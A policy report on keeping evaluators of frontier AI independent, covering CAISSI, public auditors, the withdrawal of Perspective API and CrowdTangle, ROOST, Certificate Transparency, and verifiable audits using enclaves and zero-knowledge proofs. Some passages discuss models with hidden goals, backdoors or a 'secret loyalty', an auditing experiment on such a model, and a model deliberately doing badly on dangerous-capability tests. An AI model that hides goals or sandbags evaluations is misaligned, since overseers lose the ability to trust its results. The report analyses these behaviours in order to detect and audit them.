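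The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

Together, the two stories make it fairly likely that White House officials have some say over CAISSI's staff. The Associated Press did not name the office, and it is unclear whether the informal arrangement is the October plan or something separate. Nobody has published a written instruction, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has changed a test result. If the June story is right, officials have already changed what the centre publishes, but we would need to know why they did it to call this capture.

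The administration has drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

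### The argument for public evaluators

None of this shows that governments should leave testing to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes the most careful argument for public evaluators. It compares nine auditing systems in other industries, including airliner certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software approval and the auditing of company accounts.

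Stein and colleagues first asked how much each industry needs an independent auditor. The need is greater when the risks are uncertain, an accident would harm outsiders, claims are expensive to verify, and the auditor must handle sensitive information. They then compared kinds of auditor. A firm that the audited company selects has the same motive for leniency as Gujarat's old auditors. A public body is not chosen by the company it audits, and public scrutiny gives it a reason to be careful. It can also have a legal mandate to demand evidence, and its staff can hold the security clearances needed to see it. Its main disadvantage is that it cannot easily expand or change its staff.

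In the nine cases, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. At nuclear plants, for example, public bodies judge the cybersecurity audits and share the work of collecting evidence with the plants' internal auditors.

By this reasoning, public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could do much of the other work, such as reviewing a company's governance or testing a model only through its answers. This division seems sensible because the most revealing tests also require the most trust.

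The evidence for it is limited. The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work, and nine cases cannot establish cause and effect. Stein and colleagues also stress that their categories of auditor are idealised.

CAISSI has few of the advantages that the argument for public evaluators assumes. It relies on agreements rather than a legal mandate. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work, but CAISSI gets $10 million a year. At $250,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISSI has also reportedly halted publication, and a public body that does not publish its findings escapes much of the scrutiny meant to keep it honest.

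### Who checks for loyalty to the president?

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raise an objection that more money and legal powers would not answer. They are concerned about AI models with hidden objectives. Such a model might be politically biased, contain a backdoor (a trigger that makes it misbehave under particular conditions), or have a "secret loyalty" that leads it to advance somebody's interests whenever it can.

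An executive agency has good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer or a foreign state, because such models could harm the government that uses them, but it has no reason to look for one that favours the president or another senior executive official. A model used to analyse intelligence might, for instance, ignore evidence that incriminated the official it favoured. Every government body that can now test frontier models is in the executive branch, so no part of the government has both the ability and a reason to detect this kind of bias.

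The executive also has ways to obtain such a model. It grants export licences for chips, can bring antitrust cases, and buys AI in bulk. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Dillingham and colleagues think the executive might not need to make an explicit threat, since a company hoping for a contract or quick approval may guess what officials want and provide it.

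CAISSI's mandate directs the centre to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. For American systems, it mentions capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon, but not hidden loyalties. The mandate does not forbid the centre from looking for them, but a director could avoid the subject without neglecting any listed duty.

Dillingham and colleagues argue from incentives and give no example of an administration that has asked for a secretly loyal model. A new president would also have good reason to look for models loyal to the previous one, which should deter officials who expect to lose power and companies that expect to outlast them. This deterrent is weaker if the model helps the incumbent stay in office, and it does not address harm done before the election.

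They propose a technical team that answers to Congress, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. The team would have legal authority to test the models the government uses and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until the team exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions, since many officials use the same products as everyone else.

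The interim plan is weaker than it sounds. In an experiment the essay describes, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. Outside researchers working with a commercial product would have the same limited access as the team that failed. A congressional team would therefore need power to demand weights and training data from the companies, as well as permission to test software on government computers.

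### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has much more money than CAISSI but is not obviously safer from political direction. According to the Associated Press, CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, which would put the British budget at around $80 million a year. The British institute can therefore afford more specialists and more ambitious tests, but its access to models, like CAISSI's, depends on developers' consent.

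The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it too works under a minister. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was four months before Lutnick made a similar change in Washington.

The American and British bodies once published on equal terms, and in November 2024 they released a joint pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There is no known British equivalent of the reported American halt. But a body inside a ministry normally publishes because ministers allow it, and a larger budget would not protect it if they changed their minds.

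### Ways to make a public evaluator more independent

CAISSI was easy to redirect because no statute set its mandate. The original institute grew out of an executive order, and a commerce secretary could rewrite its mandate with a press release. If Congress wrote the mandate into law, changing it would take another vote. The same law could require developers to give CAISSI access and move its role as industry's point of contact to another office.

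Developers might support part of this. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a stronger CAISI as part of a federal framework that would also override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Stigler's theory suggests caution about combining the two, because a company could get immediate relief from state laws and then oppose the centre's budget every year. Congress could reduce this risk by strengthening the centre before overriding state laws.

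A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for serious misconduct, might have prevented the abrupt change in April. It would not cover resignations, so the law would also need a deadline for appointing a successor. Courts might also strike down the protection against dismissal, if the Federation of American Scientists is right that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

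Placing the evaluator under Congress would avoid that difficulty. The president cannot dismiss the head of Congress's Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law, so a congressional evaluator could expose a dangerous model but could not order its withdrawal. The evaluator would also need protection from Congress, which closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding.

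The simplest reform is to require the evaluator to send every evaluation to Congress and the commerce secretary at the same time, with secret details in a classified annex. Officials could still keep dangerous information from the public, but could not hide an embarrassing result from everyone outside the executive branch. The reports would have to go to both parties' senior members on the relevant committees, because the president's allies may control those committees and prefer not to ask questions.

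## Monitoring tools withdrawn by their owners: Perspective API and CrowdTangle

Owners of private monitoring tools can change them without telling anyone, or close them. This gives them even more freedom than the commerce secretary, who rewrote the mandate of the government's AI testing centre with a press release. Google and Meta each ran a free tool that outside researchers came to depend on. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked how posts spread on social media, in August 2024. Google will close Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, at the end of 2026. Unannounced updates to Perspective API have already undermined published comparisons between AI models.

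### How Perspective became the standard measure of toxicity

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017, and websites used it to moderate comments. A website or researcher sends it a short text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as toxicity, insult, threat and profanity. Most research uses only the toxicity score. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave the discussion.

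Perspective's toxicity score looks more precise than it is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, note that it doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it. Jigsaw set the scale using texts that were half toxic and half harmless, a mix unlike that of real websites. Researchers label a comment toxic if its score passes a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7, but often don't report which threshold they used.

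Perspective was free, responded in a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data.

Language models produce far more text than people can read, and reading a lot of abuse is bad for people, so an automatic scorer appealed to researchers. The best-known test of this kind, RealToxicityPrompts, appeared in 2020 and consists of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split in two. A language model continues the first half of each sentence 25 times. Perspective scores the continuations, and researchers record the worst score and how often the model wrote something toxic. Stanford's HELM, a public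 ranking of language models on many tests, adopted a shorter version.

Some developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model, which hides the tool's mistakes. For example, Perspective wrongly flags a lot of African-American English as toxic, so filtering with it removes much of that dialect from the training data. If Perspective then grades the model, having learned less of the dialect does not lower the model's score.

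### The same texts, scored again

Toxicity scores are comparable only if the scorer stays the same, and Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by resubmitting texts that earlier researchers had scored with Perspective. The texts were the same, so any difference in scores came from changes to the tool.

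| Measurement | Published score | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Toxic share of text from OpenAI's text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| Rank of text-curie-001 among HELM's 37 models (1st is least toxic) | 35th | 23rd |
| Average worst-case toxicity of text from UDDIA | 33.2% | 23.6% |

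The number of toxic prompts fell by nearly half. Many of the new scores were better. Perspective's toxicity score for the harmless phrase "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 in 2020 to 0.02 in 2023. Scores rose steeply for several phrases full of obscenities that had previously scored low. Jigsaw seems to have been repairing its tool, as a responsible owner should.

The harm came from mixing old scores with new ones. HELM scored each model's text when the model joined the ranking and did not rescore it, so models that joined at different times may have been scored by different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The toxic share changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank. Results in the lower half were so close that a fall of 1.7 percentage points moved text-curie-001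 up 12 places. A model from Anthropic dropped five places although its toxic share rose only from 9.3% to 9.5%.

The error can also make a new technique look better than it is. Google's update to Perspective lowered the result for UDDIA, a method for making a language model less toxic, from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. If a researcher scored an equally good method with the updated Perspective and compared it with UDDIA's published result, the new method would appear to be a large advance, but the entire difference would come from the update.

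Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the change. Jigsaw had a mailing group for updates but warned users that it couldn't announce every one.

The least toxic models in the HELM ranking hardly changed position. Most of them came from Cohere, the AI company that employed Pozzobon and her colleagues. The researchers published their code and data, which is a good answer to any suspicion that they favoured their employer. But nobody can fully repeat the work, because Jigsaw did not offer access to old versions of Perspective.

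"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" advises researchers to rescore every text with Perspective API before comparing results. It also recommends that rankings such as HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever a model is added, so that any change in the API is noticed immediately. Both are sound recommendations, but they can be followed only while the API is available.

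### Google's reasons for closing Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February, and it won't help users move to another service. It says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate, single-purpose tool and because it wants to work on other problems.

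Both reasons are believable, and there is no evidence that Google is closing Perspective to hide anything. A general language model can now apply a website's own definition of toxicity. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software with a Perspective plug-in, have told users to switch to other tools. Perspective must also have been expensive to run, since it handled hundreds of millions of requests a day, and Google charged nothing for it. It would also have needed continual updates, because people keep inventing new slurs and coded insults.

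A website can replace Perspective fairly easily, but a researcher checking a result from 2021 needs the original tool, since another would give different scores. To reduce this problem, Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so researchers can compare a new scorer with the old one on those texts. The archive can't provide scores for new texts, such as the output of a model released next year.

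They have also asked Google to release the models themselves and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the training data. They think this would cost Google very little. Meta did something similar in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. Google might reasonably worry that abusers with their own copy of Perspective could privately reword their messages until they passed, though this is less of a concern for a model that websites are about to stop using.

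Google does not deserve all the blame. Jigsaw published tests of its own tool's biases, and Hartmann and colleagues admit that critics know so much about Perspective's failures partly because it was more open than its rivals. Researchers also kept using the tool after they knew about its problems, and they could easily repeat the mistake with OpenAI's free moderation service. OpenAI offers that service under a name that always points to the latest version, so it too can change without its users doing anything.

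### CrowdTangle and its replacement

CrowdTangle let outsiders see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting likes, comments and shares. According to a letter from members of Congress quoted by MediaPost, researchers used it to expose Russian-linked influence operations in Africa, which Facebook then shut down. People also used it to find threats against candidates of both American parties and to document war-crime propaganda by Russia and Islamic State.

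Meta announced in March 2024 that it would close CrowdTangle, and did so on 14 August, less than three months before the American presidential election. heise online's *Final end* reports that many institutions had asked Meta to wait until early 2025 and that the European Commission had criticised the timing. OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reports that Meta had already limited the tool and stopped accepting new users over the previous few years.

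CrowdTangle's replacement, Meta Content Library, is open to far fewer people. The Washington Times (2024) reports that applicants must belong to a university or another non-profit whose main activities include research. This shuts out most journalists. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* reports that tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, compared with "several hundred" researchers in the new library. One advocate for researchers told Engadget she had heard from a few users that some searches that used to return hundreds of results now returned fewer than 50. Meta says the new library is more comprehensive.

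Meta said it wanted to focus its resources on the new library, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements on data sharing and its own privacy and security standards. Stalkers and political operatives, as well as researchers, can use a tool that lets anyone search what people post, and checking applicants reduces that risk. Meta had also long argued that CrowdTangle's data could be incomplete or misleading, according to Nieman Lab.

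But Meta also had a motive of its own, because CrowdTangle was a source of embarrassing stories about the company. Meta had repeatedly disputed news stories based on the tool, and Social Media Today describes it as a point of contention inside the company in 2021. If misleading data had been the main problem, Meta could have added the missing figures and left the tool open to journalists. This motive makes the closure fit the idea of capture better than Google's closure of Perspective API does. The evidence does not prove capture, since a company that only wanted to save money and comply with new laws might have done the same.

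An AI developer that voluntarily opened a search tool for its logs could likewise restrict it later to approved universities, or close it when the results became awkward for the company.

### ROOST: safety tools that anyone may copy

Even paying customers can lose a safety tool with little notice. Twitter bought Smyte, a company that protected websites against spam and abuse, in June 2018 and shut off its service almost at once, although some customers had multi-year contracts. 9to5Mac (2018) reported that npm, a customer that distributes software packages, got about 30 minutes' notice and that its users could no longer register or publish packages.

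The chat platform Discord was among the companies that lost access to Smyte, and the experience helped persuade it to back an alternative. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that gives away software for keeping online platforms safe, launched with $28 million at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. *Launching ROOST*, by the organisation's president, François, lists Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox among the founding partners, together with philanthropies such as the Knight Foundation and organisations backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

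ROOST's first big release was Osprey, which Discord built and donated. A platform sends Osprey a record of each event, such as a login, and Osprey checks it against rules the platform's staff wrote. A rule might put a warning label on an account with a known spammer's email address and block it from logging in. Discord runs about 400 million events a day through Osprey. Bluesky, a much smaller social network, runs more than 45 million, and its rules lead to over 100,000 enforcement actions a day, according to ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*.

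ROOST bought its second tool, Coop, from Cove. Coop sends suspicious content to human reviewers and can report child sexual abuse material to the American clearinghouse for such reports. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* quotes an unnamed platform with tens of millions of users that expects to cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST also worked with OpenAI to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content using a written policy supplied by the user. Most of this software is for moderating platforms rather than testing frontier models, but both kinds of tool have the same ownership problem.

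The companies that fund and use ROOST also help to run it. François's *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* lists seven directors, including Vincent Courson, a leader at Google, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla. The journalist Maria Ressa joined later. In *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, a post on Discord's website, the board's chair wrote about Osprey and used "we" to mean Discord. A technical committee settles disputes that the programmers can't resolve. According to Bertucio's *Open by Design*, ROOST picked the committee's first members and planned to work out with them how to choose their successors.

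Discord donated one of ROOST's main tools, is its largest known user and appears to supply its chair. Google helps to govern ROOST while closing Perspective. A project that depends on a few large companies might put their needs first, or might run out of money if they lost interest. These facts don't show that ROOST serves Discord and Google at the expense of others.

### What an open licence protects

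Anyone may study, use, change and pass on ROOST's software. If ROOST closed, Bluesky could keep running its copy of Osprey, hire programmers to improve it, and share the improvements with other platforms. ROOST keeps a second copy of its code on another hosting site, and by June 2026 users had made 47 public copies of Osprey on GitHub. Most of these are probably unmaintained experiments, but one good copy would be enough to start again.

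The right to copy the code also gives a platform some protection against capture. If Discord steered Osprey towards its own needs, a group of smaller platforms could develop their own version. ROOST has a reason to listen to them because they could leave in this way, an option Perspective's users never had with Google.

Users also control when their copy changes. ROOST numbers its releases, and anyone who prefers an older version can keep it. Shen promises in *Osprey 1.1.0* that a rule written for version 1.0 will work the same way in 1.1.0. If Google had released Perspective's models this way, Pozzobon and colleagues could have scored every text in HELM with a single version, and the ranking would have stayed comparable. But outsiders would still need a record they can verify to know which version a platform is actually running, because an open licence does not prove this.

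A licence also does not provide hosting, so Osprey's users must run the software themselves or pay someone to do so. At least one company has announced that it will run Coop for customers, and such a company could cut them off, as Twitter cut off Smyte's customers. They would then have an outage, but they could install the same software elsewhere, which Smyte's customers could not do.

Someone must also keep the software up to date. Five Discord engineers spent months separating Osprey from the company's internal systems before anyone else could use it, according to Miller and Ayu in *Osprey*. Bluesky may be able to do that kind of work, but a forum with two volunteers can't. A frozen copy of Perspective would likewise have become steadily worse at recognising new insults, though it would have been ideal for checking old results.

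The missing data can matter more than the code. Discord uses 2,288 rules and 99 functions with Osprey, but it released only a small set of the functions and none of its rulebook. Miller and Ayu explain that some of the withheld material depends heavily on Discord's internal databases. Keeping the rules private also makes it harder for spammers to avoid them, but new users of the engine have to work out for themselves what to look for. In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) acknowledges that some of the most urgently needed open tools for child safety still don't exist.

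An open licence would have done almost nothing to preserve CrowdTangle. Researchers could have copied the code, but they would have had no posts to search, because those were on Meta's computers. Keeping such a tool running would take a law that requires the company to share its data and specifies who may see it. Meta built the new library partly to satisfy such laws, so they evidently have some effect, but most journalists still lost access.

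Hartmann and colleagues only partly solve the remaining problem, which is funding. They want any successor to Perspective to have enough separate funders that losing one would slow the work without ending it. They do not estimate what a successor would cost, and research grants usually run out long before a tool stops needing repairs. ROOST has several large donors, which is better than Perspective's one. But four of its founding partners are technology companies, which could all cut back at once in a bad year for the industry.

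## Public records that anyone can check: Certificate Transparency and its uses for AI

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose signature browsers accepted as proof that a website was genuine. The intruder made a false certificate for Google, and somebody then used it against Google's users in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets outsiders see what companies like DigiNotar have signed. Researchers have since proposed similar records for AI, where outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's word for which model it tested, how the model scored, and whether customers get that same model.

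### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens a secure page, the website sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and in 2011 any of them could sign a certificate for any website without the owner finding out.

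The security firm Fox-IT, which DigiNotar hired to investigate, counted 531 false certificates, including ones for Facebook, Skype and the CIA (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*). DigiNotar had noticed the first of them on 19 July and cancelled more than 300 by the end of the month. But the public learned of the false Google certificate only on 29 August, after Chrome warned a user in Iran about it and the user posted on a Google forum. By then it had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran. Whoever held the certificate could have read those users' email and stolen the cookies that kept them logged in.

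DigiNotar's own records had no entry for the Google certificate, and the intruder had deleted parts of the logs on several servers. The company therefore could not say how many false certificates it had signed.

### How the public logs work

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, published the technical design. The project's own guide, Certificate Transparency, describes how it works in practice.

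1. The certificate authority checks the applicant and writes a draft certificate, which browsers will not accept.
2. It sends the draft to several public logs. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the draft within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
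4. A visitor's browser looks for the timestamps. Chrome and Safari require at least two and will not trust a certificate without them.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the new entries and alert website owners to certificates they did not order.

An authority can still sign a false certificate, but browsers reject it unless it is in the logs, where the website's real owner can see it.

### The hash tree and its arithmetic

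The operator of a log might also be dishonest, or might come under pressure to remove an embarrassing entry. The logs use hashes to guard against this. A hash is a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in these logs, that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

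Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log with seven certificates. The software hashes each certificate, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, producing *g*, *h* and *i* in order. The seventh certificate's hash has no partner, so it moves up unchanged. The software then combines *g* and *h* into *k*, *i* and the seventh hash into *l*, and *k* and *l* into a single root hash, which the operator signs.

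An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For the fourth certificate, the operator supplies the hash of the third, together with *g* and *l*. The person checking hashes the fourth certificate and combines the result with the third hash to get *h*. Combining *h* with *g* gives *k*, and combining *k* with *l* gives a root. If this matches the root the operator signed, the certificate is in the log.

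Doubling the size of the log adds only one more layer to the tree, and so one more hash to the proof. A log of about a billion (2³⁰) entries needs a proof of 30 hashes, which at 32 bytes each is 960 bytes. An undated counter on the Certificate Transparency website showed about 2.56 billion certificates logged since 2013. If they were all in one tree, a proof would take 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes, which is small enough for a phone to check without downloading the log.

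A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root, *k*, when the log had four certificates. When the log has grown to seven, the operator supplies *l*, and the monitor combines it with *k*. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered or deleted one of them, that half of the tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find an *l* that combined with *k* to give the new root. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

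A dishonest operator could still keep two logs that each pass these tests, showing one to the monitors and the other to a victim. An older version of the Certificate Transparency guide therefore says that monitors must also exchange what they have seen. Two different signed roots for the same log at the same size would prove that the operator had cheated.

### The evidence against Symantec

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a draft certificate for google.com that it had never requested. It came from Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec said that its staff had made such certificates for testing and that the certificates had put nobody at risk.

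Symantec admitted to issuing 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), a post on Google's security blog, reports that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

At the time, Chrome required logging only for the most expensive type of certificate, so the logs showed only part of the problem. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

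In January 2017, somebody posted on a public Mozilla forum about other questionable Symantec certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages, ending in October 2018. Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading", according to CircleID (2017), but announced that it would sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

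The logs showed that Symantec's first audit of itself was wrong, though the final decision also rested on the 2017 investigation. Google shared its findings with other companies that decide which authorities to trust, so that they could check the evidence themselves. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the eventual ban as a consensus among browser makers.

### Who reads the logs and who sets the rules

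A public record is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that owns the service, missed all 12, even though it runs certificate logs and sells monitoring to others.

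In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admitted that "we failed three times" when it missed certificates that Fina had issued without permission. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters were too crude, and it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because there would have been too many alerts to read. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes the same problem for customers, who got an alert for every routine renewal. Outsiders spotted the Fina certificates, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. It called the discovery lucky because Fina had logged the certificates even though most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not require this.

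The system also depends heavily on a few companies. Google engineers designed it, Google launched the first log in 2013, and until 2022 Chrome required a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. Anyone can run a log, but its timestamps have little value unless Google or Apple puts the log on an approved list. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it helps decide whether browsers trust its competitors.

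This concentrates power in Google, although public evidence limits how Google can use it. If Google punished a certificate authority unfairly, the authority and other browser makers could examine the same log entries and object. Anyone could also point out a favoured authority's mistakes if Google ignored them. These checks would not help much if Google changed Chrome's rules and the other browser makers accepted the change.

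### Running an AI test inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines a public log with a way to test an AI model that its developer will not hand over. The auditor also needs to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model on them.

Their solution is an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change its contents. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that a particular program ran on particular inputs.

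1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts up with published software, creates an encryption key, and issues an attestation showing which software it is running. The developer and the auditor each check this.
3. The developer encrypts the model and uploads it to the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions. Neither can see the other's material.
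4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. A second attestation ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and goes into a public log.
5. Customers later use the model inside another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the customer's prompt and the test result.

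The researchers tried this with a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. In the table, tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
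| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At these prices, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without one and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to compare the GPU with ordinary cores, leaving out the cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but had not built that version. In 2025 such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which would rule out models too large for one GPU.

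The enclave was also too small for the full model, so the researchers compressed the model. Their system can prove which original a compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model's knowledge score was 7.5 percentage points lower than the original's. The rate of toxic replies was nearly the same, at 2.4% against 2.6%, but the gap might be larger on another safety test. If a developer audited the compressed model and sold the full one, the audit results would only approximate the behaviour of the model it sold.

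Everyone involved must trust the company that makes the hardware, which in this experiment was Amazon's cloud business. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, and a successful attack could expose the model or forge a result. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from different makers and let readers decide which to believe, but each extra copy of the model is another that could leak. A GPU version might depend on Nvidia, one of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors, in which case Nvidia would supply the hardware used to verify its own audits.

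### Proving a score without revealing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting a hardware maker. They let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used them to prove AI test scores.

The developer first converts its model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy. Software then creates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer runs the model on a public test in the normal way and records the answers. For each answer, it makes a proof that a model with a particular hash gave that answer to that question. It publishes the proofs as a bundle, and anyone with the small key can check them and work out the score.

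A developer may not want to publish all of a model's answers, because a competitor could use them to train a copy. It can instead publish only the total score, with a further proof that the score is correct. This takes more computation, and somebody must still check the code that calculates the score. Publishing only the total also hides problems that individual answers would reveal. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a good overall score can conceal much better results for white men than for everyone else.

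Proofs are quick to check but slow to make. Each proof took 3.1 seconds to make for a small image classifier with 19,800 parameters. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, each took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key, but anyone could then check the proof in under three seconds.

For a language model, each proof covers only one token. At 2,781 seconds per proof, a multiple-choice test with 500 one-token answers would take about 16 days on one machine, and a single written answer of 100 tokens would take more than three days. Several machines could share the work, but these times are for a very small model. The Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues tested has 32,000 times as many parameters. South and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their system was too slow for frontier models, and a year later Schnabl and colleagues described it as orders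 of magnitude slower than their own. Newer methods may have narrowed the gap.

The method requires some trust because its proofs depend on a shared file of public numbers, and anyone who kept the secret values used to create that file could forge a proof. Groups usually create such files together, using a procedure that is safe as long as at least one participant destroys their part of the secret.

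South and colleagues also suggest a way to check which model customers are getting with less computation. The developer answers normally, but customers can later challenge some of the answers, and the developer must then prove that those came from the model with the published hash. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, 20 random challenges would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of catching it. If it had done so for only 1%, a 95% chance of catching it would require about 300 challenges. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a developer that routinely swaps models to save money, but could easily miss one that does it only for a few important customers.

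### An honest score on a poor test

Either method would make it much harder for a developer to invent a score, but the test itself may still be useless. South and colleagues write that the proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could choose easy questions and prove that its model answered them well. Schnabl and colleagues note that a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The enclave would then sign the misleading result.

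Keeping the questions secret makes this harder to notice. The hash of a secret test can show that two models faced the same questions, but not what the questions were. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a regulator sees the questions and must approve them. The public must then trust the regulator's judgement, and a developer that wanted an easy test could lobby the regulator for one.

Developers could also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. A log could prevent this if developers had to enter the hashes of the model and the test before each run, much as certificate authorities log a draft certificate before issuing the final one. Readers would then see any test that started but never produced a result. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave issues an early attestation, but it identifies only the enclave's software and key, not the model or the test.

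A proof of a test score also does not show which model people are using. Both designs need a second check for that, which adds overhead each time somebody uses the model. Even if the parameters match, the model may behave differently, because a developer can change its hidden instructions or remove a filter that blocks dangerous replies without changing any parameters. For the check to detect such changes, the developer would have to include the instructions and filters in what it hashes.

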